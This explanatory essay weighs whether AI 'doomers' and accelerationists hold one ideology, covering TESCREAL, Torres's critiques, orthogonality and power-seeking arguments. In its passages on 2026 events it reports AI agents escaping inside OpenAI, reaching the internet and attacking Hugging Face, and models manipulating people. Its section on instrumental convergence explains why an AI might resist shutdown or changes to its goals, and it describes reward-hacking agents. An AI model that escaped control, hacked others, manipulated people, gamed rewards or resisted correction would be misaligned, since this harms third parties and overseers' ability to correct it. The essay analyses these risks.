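# AI doomers and accelerationists: one ideology or two?

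## Who the doomers and the accelerationists are

"Doomers" and "accelerationists" are popular names for two groups that disagree about how fast to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Doomers argue that AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly one that kills everyone, and they want governments or companies to slow the work down or stop it. Accelerationists expect AI to cure diseases and make the world much richer, and they regard delay as the greater danger. Some critics say that the two groups share one ideology and disagree only about whether the outcome will be good. That claim is hard to judge from the labels alone, because people within each group want very different things and many people in the debate belong to neither.

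"Doomer" and "decel", short for "decelerationist", are words used by opponents. Accelerationists apply "decel" to almost anyone who favours going slower. Kaste (2025), a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR, kept "AI Doomers" in quotation marks. Accelerationists, by contrast, chose their name for themselves. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put "accelerationist" in his Twitter profile, as the philosopher Émile P. Torres noted in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. "Risk advocates" is a more neutral name for the doomers, and a more accurate one, since many of them think people can still avoid the catastrophe they warn of.

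### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* opens with some of the competing definitions, including one from the charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT: "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A machine could meet this economic definition and still fail at many things people do.

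Superintelligence, a further step, is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described it as what the leading companies are trying to build. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude.

Most people in this debate have in mind a route called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better, and so on. If this loop runs very fast, people call it an intelligence explosion.

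Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Kaste, in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, asks how engineers would keep an AI on people's side if they built one smarter than people. This is hard partly because engineers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing out their rules line by line, so nobody can simply read off a system's aims.

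An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People argue about the second half of that definition because they disagree about what humanity's prospects are. In Torres's reading, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread the term, counts anything that would prevent a "posthuman" utopia in space as an existential risk. Many people who use the term today mean only the risk that everyone dies.

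### Risk advocates: ban it, regulate it, or build it carefully

The best-known advocate of a ban is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. He works with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with its president, Nate Soares. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its treaty proposal, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods", a condition the book's title leaves out. The full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would leave today's safe uses alone and halt dangerous advances in capability until development can go ahead without these risks, so even this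 ban is, on paper, a very long pause. Politicians have begun to take up the idea, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain.

A larger and more mixed group wants a pause or strict rules. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, organised the 2023 open letter calling on laboratories to stop training their most advanced systems for six months. Thousands signed it, including Elon Musk. By September 2026 the institute's requests had become more specific. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), asked for independent and binding oversight, and for an immediate limit on recursive self-improvement until researchers have made it safe. Brakel also wanted governments to fund technology that can verify what AI hardware is doing, because a future deal between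 the United States and China would need a way to check compliance.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in creating modern AI, belongs here too. He has compared the guardrails he wants to nuclear arms controls (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). In October 2026 he and his fellow prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). But Bengio is also trying to build advanced AI that is trustworthy, through LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The Canadian and German governments have put CAN$300 million into it.

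Some people warn about AI while building it. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed a public statement that acknowledged a "risk of extinction from AI". Amodei had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic because he thought OpenAI was not taking the technology's dangers seriously enough. On September 12, 2026, he called on the whole industry to slow down (Zhou, 2026, *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*). Later that month he and Altman both proposed that inspectors work on site at AI companies, but neither company has stopped building AI.

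Other risk advocates find this hard to accept. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complained that companies admit to catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solution, and then plead that they are locked in a race. Two weeks later, Bengio (2026) published an open letter urging researchers who care about safety to leave the leading companies. Journalists also disagree about how to classify the chief executives. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the debate by the news agency AFP, places Amodei among the doomers and Altman in a "cautious middle", although both run leading companies in the same race.

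### Accelerationists: a creed, an industry and a government

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Its founders named it as a play on effective altruism, a movement that uses calculation to decide how to do good and funds much work on AI risk. They believe the growth of technology and intelligence is good and that people should speed it up.

Venture capitalists have more money and more political influence. Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in technology companies, has called the development of AI "a moral obligation". According to a column in the British magazine Prospect, he used his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" to condemn ideas that he thinks hold technology back, including "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He and his allies fund political action committees that support pro-AI candidates in both American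 parties, and Anthropic now leads an effort to match their spending. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, argues more narrowly that small companies cannot absorb the cost of safety rules as easily as large ones can.

Accelerationists in this circle often describe their opponents as a well-financed "cult", or as a front for big companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Funding is a fair concern, but it applies to both sides. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) traced much of the campaign against risk advocates to industry insiders and political groups with interests of their own, but conceded that the risk advocates also have well-funded organisations. Jensen Huang, another prominent advocate of going faster, has a financial interest because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on.

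Some government officials are accelerationists for a different reason: they want their country to win. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly the White House's "AI czar", links the investors to the officials. A person can hold the officials' view without expecting superintelligence, just as a government might want to lead in shipbuilding or steel.

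The people furthest from the officials take the danger seriously and want to build anyway. On LessWrong, where many of the arguments about AI risk first took shape, wolajacy (2026) argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting "a moderate existential risk". The post's practical argument was that a pause would frighten investors and that the work would be difficult to restart. This author is much closer to Yudkowsky than to a trade official on the forecast, and even on the risk.

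### People in neither camp

The public argument about AI has had more than two sides almost from the start. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) distinguished people who worry about the far future, people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes are doing now, and people focused on revenue or national security. McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) likewise described a range of competing voices.

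AI ethics researchers study present harms, including biased software that helps decide criminal cases or welfare claims, the treatment of the workers behind AI products, and the environmental damage from training very large models. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work at Google, is one of the most prominent. Many in this group regard talk of AGI as part of the problem. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, concluded in *The AGI Mythology* that such talk makes the industry's current path look inevitable and therefore hard to contest.

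Sceptics doubt the forecast itself. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes "responsible" sceptics, who accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that superintelligence will arrive as soon, or change the world as abruptly, as its prophets expect. Williams's examples include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a "normal technology", which will spread and come under control much as electricity did. Pinker wants to separate AI safety, which he considers an ordinary engineering concern, from AI doom, the subject of his essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). The essay was part of a testy public exchange with the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who had called Pinker's writing on the subject "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven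 Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026).

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, shows how rough these boundaries are. AFP's guide lists him with the accelerationists, but he is known in this debate for dismissing the existential danger as overblown, and someone can believe that without wanting to speed up AI development.

### The seven TESCREAL movements

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that, in their view, drive the pursuit of AGI. The letters roughly follow the order in which the movements appeared. The descriptions below come mostly from Globaia's digest of their 2024 paper.

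- Transhumanism: people can and should use technology to remake their bodies and minds, and so become "posthuman".
- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, which began in 1988 and joined a libertarian politics to a belief in limitless growth.
- Singularitarianism: self-improving AI will bring on the "Singularity", a point after which change comes too fast for humans to comprehend.
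- Cosmism, in its modern form: posthumans and sentient AIs will spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism: the community around LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009, whose members try to correct their own biases and reason with probabilities. It has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can. The movement began with global poverty, and part of it moved on to AI.
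- Longtermism: the effects of our acts on the far future are among the most important moral considerations, since most of the people who will ever live may live then.

TESCREAL is a broad term coined by critics. Torres counts anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies as a "TESCREAList," which includes both Yudkowsky and Altman. Andreessen proudly adopted the label. Gebru and Torres also grant that not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to these worldviews, as Jaiswal (2025) noted in the research summary *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

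### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Williams recounted that in 2022 a group of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, put the odds of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. During 2026 AI systems found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software and solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and another of the prize problems.

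The research organisation METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and, Williams reported, every three to four months since 2024. METR also found that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and that AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up. Recursive self-improvement is therefore no longer purely hypothetical, but people still disagree about how far and how fast it will go, and superintelligence remains a goal.

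Control has not kept pace. In a LessWrong post published a year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's screen name) and Sabien (2026) dated the first escapes to May, when AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) broke loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet. In July OpenAI's agents hacked other companies, with hundreds of agents taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In a separate incident, Anthropic's models manipulated people online. Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic until late August, thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's.

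## The claim that the two camps hold one ideology

In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres argued that accelerationists and effective altruists were much closer than many journalists had suggested, and called their quarrel a "family dispute". Those journalists had described the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and his return within a week, as a fight between effective altruists, who wanted to slow AI down, and accelerationists, who wanted to speed it up. On a map of ideologies five feet wide and five feet tall, Torres wrote, effective accelerationism and effective altruism would be about an inch apart, and AI ethics would be about three feet from both.

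The claim covers fewer people than it first seems to. On the doomer side, Torres means longtermists rather than all effective altruists, many of whom work on poverty or animal welfare and have little interest in AGI. On the accelerationist side, Torres mainly means e/acc, as its founder Guillaume Verdon and its admirer Marc Andreessen describe it. Neither group obviously includes a trade official who wants America to beat China, or a computer scientist like Bengio who began to worry about AI late in his career.

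### What Torres says they share, and what Torres concedes

Torres argues mostly by pairing quotations. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, wrote that if future people are well off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, and Verdon's circle wants "pro-population growth policies". MacAskill and Verdon both fear stagnation and want people to settle space. Verdon wants to spread "the light of consciousness" to the stars, and Elon Musk, who has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", wants to maintain that light. Torres describes both groups as libertarian and friendly to capitalism, though longtermists make an exception for AGI. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days while Altman was out, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc" about everything except human-level AI. Verdon said that the two movements "align on quite a few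 things".

Some of Torres's pairs are weaker. Verdon wants humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they can use all the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Torres matches this with the longtermist Toby Ord's proposal to add a fourth level for a civilisation that uses the energy of the whole universe. But Ord was extending a classification system. Torres, not Ord, adds that leading longtermists would call reaching the top a key part of humanity's potential.

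Torres also concedes three differences, and says they are "not trivial":

- **Risk.** Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". Many longtermists think that AGI will kill everyone by default if it arrives before researchers have solved alignment.
- **Government.** Longtermists want states to regulate the companies building AGI. Accelerationists expect competition to do better, since a thousand good AGIs could hold off a bad one.
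- **The final goal.** Verdon wants civilisation to use as much energy as possible. Longtermists want as much moral value as possible, which might mean the total amount of happiness in the universe.

Torres plays down the last of these by suggesting that using more energy might be the best way to produce more value. It might, but using more energy does not always produce more value. A galaxy full of machines that used up the output of every star and felt nothing would be a triumph by Verdon's energy measure, but Bostrom lists such an outcome as a kind of existential catastrophe. Verdon would probably dislike it too, since he and a colleague called the loss of consciousness "the absolute worst outcome", but in that case he does not really want to maximise energy use.

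Torres has a good case for placing the two movements close together based on their hopes for the distant future, but Verdon and Yudkowsky are at opposite extremes on what governments should do in the next five years.

### Two sides of the same coin

Gebru and Torres turned the argument into an academic paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", which the online journal First Monday published in April 2024. The paper calls AGI utopia and AGI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". According to Jaiswal's summary, they point out that the prominent figures who warn of existential risk also say the potential benefits are worth the risk. They then describe four harms that come from trying to build AGI and trying to prevent the apocalypse.

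The first is that companies build "unscoped" systems, which have no defined task, so nobody can design proper tests of what they should be used for. The second is that the systems' use of energy and data harms marginalised groups most. The third is that companies talk about AI as if it were human, and so escape blame for exploiting workers and deceiving users. The fourth is that companies present the pursuit of AGI as "AI safety", which lets them pose as humanity's guardians while releasing unsafe products and gathering power.

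Three of these harms come from building AGI. Only the fourth has much to do with warning about it, and it concerns companies that do both. This is a serious criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it hardly applies to MIRI, which wants AGI development to stop. If development did stop, the first three harms would probably shrink.

Gebru had explained the link between the two camps differently in 2023, at a public event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. She described a cycle in which Musk helped fund DeepMind, a company founded to create AGI, then warned of disaster and co-founded OpenAI after Google bought DeepMind. When Microsoft put money into OpenAI, he signed the letter calling for a pause and then announced an AI company of his own. "It's the same people," Gebru said. She thought Musk had been perfectly consistent, because he predicts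 an apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading company. This account of Musk is persuasive, but it concerns rivalry for control, not ideology, and it does not explain why people with no company to promote also warn of catastrophe.

Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, used the term "TESCREAL" as critically as Gebru and Torres do, and called it essential to understanding a debate that otherwise seems "esoteric, if not entirely insane".

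### Three claims that need different evidence

"One ideology" can mean that the two camps believe the same things, that they have the same origins, or that they cause the same harm. Critics often switch between these claims without saying so, and each needs its own evidence.

| Version | What it claims | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content | Both camps hold the same beliefs and want the same future | Both endorse the same goals in their own words; people who change their minds about the risk change camps and keep their other views | Many members reject the goals, or the goals lead to different choices even when people agree about the risk |
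| Same descent | The same founders, communities and funders produced both camps | Records of shared membership, money and influence | Large parts of either camp began elsewhere |
| Same effect | Both draw attention and money towards AGI and away from present harms | Funding, news coverage or laws on present harms shrink because talk of AGI grows | Concern about both grows together, or the camps push policy in opposite directions |

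Torres's definitions show how easily different versions of the claim can be confused. In the earlier Truthdig essay on TESCREAL, Torres first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, but later requires only links to more than one. The looser definition concerns people's associations rather than their beliefs, so a person could easily meet it without endorsing most of the seven.

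Hostility between the camps doesn't show whether they hold one ideology or two, because people can hate each other either way. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Yudkowsky condemned the attack but put some of the blame on accelerationists, and Andreessen wrote of an "apocalypse cult" whose preachers were responsible for their followers' violence. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reported that Torres still saw a family quarrel among people "who share most everything else". The case for one ideology has to rest on what the camps believe, where they came from and what they do.

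### Yudkowsky and Andreessen as a test of shared beliefs

Yudkowsky and Andreessen are the pair that critics most often group together. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan objected to this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* but accepted part of the argument. Brennan wrote that the two men's disagreement rests on shared assumptions: that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very quickly, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would likewise see Republicans and Democrats as similar, since both think that citizens should elect their leaders. Brennan complained that Torres rarely separates what people believe from the premises of their conversations. Many effective altruists, for example, accept the arguments about AI risk but reject transhumanism.

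The distinction is useful, but it does not quite fit the pair Brennan chose. The last assumption on the list is that our descendants *should* spread across the stars. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think so, they share a goal as well as the background to an argument.

By 2026 Brennan saw less agreement between the two camps. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to be "transformative the same way the internet was", while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make us immortal and put a Dyson sphere (a vast shell of solar collectors) around the sun. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement that both men expect the future to get very strange very quickly. Andreessen's own writing does not settle the question. He stresses economic productivity, as an internet investor might, but he also lists interstellar travel among the things AI could help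 achieve. Brennan still acknowledged that rationalists dislike Andreessen partly because "we have very similar views in a lot of ways", and compared the feud to one between different kinds of Lutherans.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how people imagine AI's future, compared material from MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. All three recognised that AI could transform society but disagreed sharply about how. MIRI described a possible apocalypse and asked for strict limits. Andreessen described a source of growth that nobody should restrain. DAIR rejected both the fear and the celebration. A belief that AI will be "transformative" is therefore too weak a test of a shared ideology, because Gebru's own institute would pass it. The comparison is weaker evidence against Torres's claim about ultimate goals, since Torres complains that risk advocates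 leave those goals out of what they tell the public.

### Torres's later argument about human replacement

Since 2025, Torres has focused less on the odds of catastrophe and more on what both camps would count as success. In *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres (2025) described a worldview, common among technology leaders such as Musk and Peter Thiel, in which replacing people with digital posthumans counts as progress. Torres extended the charge to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

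Torres first argues that the book's title leaves out that Yudkowsky and Soares object to building superintelligence soon but would like somebody to build it eventually. Torres has good evidence for this. MIRI wrote in a 2024 report that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", and the ban in its treaty proposal is temporary.

The second charge is more serious. Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing "final extinction", in which our species dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants, and not "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out whether or not it leaves descendants. The main evidence is a remark by Yudkowsky that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, though he added that people do not face this choice. The remark shows that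 he puts something above the survival of the species, but not that he is indifferent to whether living people die. Brennan, who knows him, calls him "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met".

Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, though Torres thinks nobody is close to building one. Unlike them, Torres thinks nobody could ever control one, and so wants a permanent ban. This makes Torres a kind of risk advocate, but one who rejects the goal of a posthuman future altogether. So critics cannot infer someone's ideology from a warning about AI alone, and have to ask what the person would want if the danger went away.

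In October 2026, Torres applied that test to Musk and Scott Alexander in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). Torres began with a post in which Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over to it, and many readers took Musk to mean that humanity's job is to start up its replacement. Torres then turned to Alexander's open letter to Steven Pinker, in which Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

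Alexander clearly thinks that never building superintelligence would be a terrible loss, and a convinced accelerationist could have written the same sentence. But the passage does not mention human extinction. Torres still calls Alexander a "pro-extinctionist", while describing a future in which AI would transform "those who want to be transformed". Even if people could choose to stay as they are, that future might end badly for them, but Torres has to argue for that separately.

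A week earlier, in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) had also conceded that many in the TESCREAL movement reject "AI successionism". Successionists want to hand the world to machines as humanity's rightful heirs, even if people go extinct. Most of those who reject this want the posthumans to be "extensions of us", meaning people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. Torres considers the difference small because *Homo sapiens* disappears either way, but it matters to people who hope to become posthuman themselves, because they would survive only if posthumans are extensions of us.

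The two camps may differ more than Torres allows. An early e/acc website said that its founders had "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Yudkowsky cares a great deal about what kind of mind comes next, and fears that superintelligence will replace us with something that has none of the qualities he values.

*The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) describes Torres's time as an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019, and presents the movement's worldview as what Torres believed at the time. This is valuable testimony about longtermists and transhumanists, but Torres's membership ended three years before e/acc began. Torres is now also a campaigner, and is working with about 15 academics and activists to found an "anti-TESCREAL institute" (Torres, 2026, *Humor and Dread*).

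### Shared origins are easier to show

Gebru and Torres make a stronger case when they argue that the two camps share origins. Their paper draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Torres compares the resulting movements to suburbs that have spread until nobody can find the borders between them. One of the best examples in the earlier Truthdig essay is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI".

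The two most eminent risk advocates, Bengio and Hinton, do not fit this history. Gebru acknowledged this at the 2023 event, saying that Bengio "was not in that bundle" and that Hinton had not been either. Both came from deep learning, the research on neural networks that produced today's AI. She attributed their change of mind to personal influence, noting that Bengio had talked to Max Tegmark and that Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI. She may be right about how the arguments reached them, but a scientist can accept an argument about AI risk without accepting everything else its inventors believed, just as people accept Newton's physics without his theology.

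Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, made a broader criticism, telling Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and "ignores many other strands in the history of AI". Torres acknowledges at least one of these strands, granting in the Truthdig essay that Microsoft and Google are after profit, but insists that profit alone cannot explain why companies chose AGI as the goal.

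### Whether both camps crowd out present harms

Molly White's *Effective obfuscation*, written for Citation Needed soon after the OpenAI affair, focuses on the consequences of the two movements' beliefs rather than their genealogy. White observed that both movements assume a super-powerful AGI will arrive soon. Once people believe that AI might kill everyone tomorrow, or cure every disease, they have little attention left for its hidden low-paid workers, algorithmic bias or the artists whose rights it erodes. White thought this very convenient for the people who stand to profit.

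White's argument survives most of the objections to Torres's because it does not depend on whether Yudkowsky and Andreessen want the same future, or whether Bengio ever met an Extropian. But it also conflicts with Torres's view that the TESCREAL ideologies started the race to build AGI. White regards both philosophies as a thin cover for greed and inflated egos. If that is correct, the ideologies explain rather little, and Silicon Valley would have raced to build AGI without them.

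The evidence that talk of superintelligence crowds out other concerns about AI is suggestive at best. Gebru recalled that when CNN asked Hinton about her worries over language models, he called them minuscule compared with his own. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that monitors automated decision-making, argued in a 2025 position paper that treating superintelligence as destiny puts it above democratic governance, the environment and corporate accountability. It noted that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. But that money might not otherwise have gone to research on bias or working conditions, since a donor who fears extinction might well have spent it on preventing pandemics.

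Better evidence would show that AI ethics budgets fell because funders moved to AGI, or that reading about extinction made people in an experiment care less about biased software. White offered no evidence of this kind. The assumption that AGI is near has also become much harder to dismiss since 2023, although even a correct forecast can draw attention away from other subjects.

The effects of the two camps also differ most on oversight, the issue they fight over hardest. Risk advocates such as Brakel want binding oversight, under which inspectors who could examine a model for dangerous abilities could also examine it for bias. Accelerationists oppose most rules that would allow such inspections.

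## What both camps believe about superintelligence, and where their reasoning parts

The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe is a series of claims, and people can reject it at any step. Accelerationists usually accept the first claim, a forecast about superintelligence, but reject the later claims about its dangers. The table shows the typical view in each camp, though both have exceptions.

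| Claim | Risk advocates | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible | Yes | Yes |
| AGI is near | Mostly yes | Mostly yes |
| AGI will improve itself | Mostly yes, and they fear it | Mostly yes, and they welcome it |
| It will transform the world | Yes | Yes, though some expect a change more like the internet |
| Its goals need not be good | Yes | Possible in theory, unlikely in practice |
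| Most goals give it reasons to seek power | Mostly yes | Mostly no, or rival AIs will keep it in check |
| Researchers will not solve alignment in time | Yudkowsky is nearly sure of it; Bengio hopes to prove him wrong | No |
| Slowing down is possible and would help | Mostly yes | No |

### The forecast they share

Williams calls the shared forecast the "superintelligence perspective" and divides it into three claims: that recursive self-improvement will begin within a few years, that it will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then transform the world much faster than electricity or the internet did. On this view, a century of technological progress might perhaps fit into a decade. Williams attributes it to many people in AI, AI safety and the rationalist and effective altruist communities, but a supporter of e/acc could also accept all three claims.

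Critics are right that this is a distinctive set of beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Some of those answers look dated after the progress of 2026, but they show that many people in the field did not share the forecast that both camps take for granted. Some critics still reject it outright.

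Two people who both expect AI to transform the world may still disagree about whether it will take three years or thirty, and thirty years would give alignment researchers far more time to work.

### Why an intelligent machine could have bad goals

Many accelerationists stop accepting the argument at the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A very intelligent machine could therefore have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like these than one with human values.

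Bostrom argues that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths, if there are any. He is replying to the natural objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is right and then want to do it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

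The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and critics often attack a stronger claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for example, calls the paperclip story "highly unrealistic" because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. This objection may be a good reason to doubt that real AI systems will acquire such goals, since language models learn from human writing, which is full of human values. But it does not refute Bostrom's thesis, because he never said that absurd goals were likely. An accelerationist can accept the thesis and still expect that engineers, customers and competition will produce machines with decent goals. Verdon adds an argument from thermodynamics.

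### Why it might seek power

A machine with a foolish goal would do little harm if it stayed where its makers put it. The instrumental convergence thesis, from the same paper by Bostrom, is meant to explain why it might not. Suppose an AI's only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It cannot continue if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It will calculate fewer digits if someone gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to protect the one it has. It also has a reason to get more computers, because they would help it calculate. It would have these reasons even if it did not hate anyone or enjoy power. The same reasoning works for most other goals, so people could predict some of an AI's behaviour without knowing its ultimate goal.

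Risk advocates need both theses. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that, if orthogonality is true, a very capable system may not care about human welfare or have any built-in aversion to power. Without such an aversion, nothing would offset the AI's reasons to acquire more power.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that risk advocates have run three different claims together:

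- Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would actually pursue power.
- Many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last claim leads to catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that the usual arguments do not establish it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. An AI with several goals might likewise want more computers but refuse to hurt anyone to get them.

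Some researchers have tried to prove that AI will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that in a simple mathematical model, most possible goals favour keeping options open, and being switched off removes them all. Thorstad objects that wanting to keep options open is very different from wanting to overthrow humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also concludes that nobody yet has a satisfactory general proof, or even formulation, of the claim that power is a convergent goal.

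These objections weaken the argument for near-certain doom more than the argument for taking precautions. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats convergence as applying only to systems that are capable enough and pursue goals persistently enough. On that reading, risk advocates have to show which real systems meet the conditions, and accelerationists cannot dismiss the danger just because nobody has proved it for every possible machine.

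### Whether engineers can give AI good goals in time

Engineers can fail at alignment in at least two ways, and Thorstad gives examples of both. They may reward the wrong thing. Researchers rewarded one simple agent for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Or an agent may learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, but it also learned to value the keys themselves. In a place full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

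Thorstad does not think such failures will grow into catastrophes, because the agents in these examples were very simple and language models understand a great deal about morality. To test this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, as a superintelligence does in an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

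That answer became less reassuring in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Those agents could presumably have explained why hacking other companies is wrong, so a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what it will do when working alone towards a goal. But the attack was very far from disempowering humanity, so it does not establish the catastrophic claim that Thorstad disputes.

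Yudkowsky and most accelerationists would draw opposite lessons from the failure of a weaker AI system. Most accelerationists would argue that each failure helps engineers make the next system safer, provided failures come one at a time and people can recover from them. Yudkowsky would reply that experience with weaker systems may not be enough if the first serious failure of a superintelligence kills everyone.

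### A worked example: whether to wait ten years

Whether to build now or wait also depends on what people lose while they wait. Let V be the value of a future in which superintelligence goes well, and p the chance that building it now destroys that future. Building now is then worth (1 − p)V.

Waiting T years gives researchers time to remove some of the risk. Call the amount they remove d. But waiting also costs a share c of the value each year, so it is worth (1 − p + d)V(1 − cT). Waiting is the better choice when

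d > (1 − p)cT / (1 − cT).

V, the size of the prize, has dropped out, so it gives nobody a reason to hurry. The case for hurrying depends on the fraction of the prize that would be lost with each year of delay.

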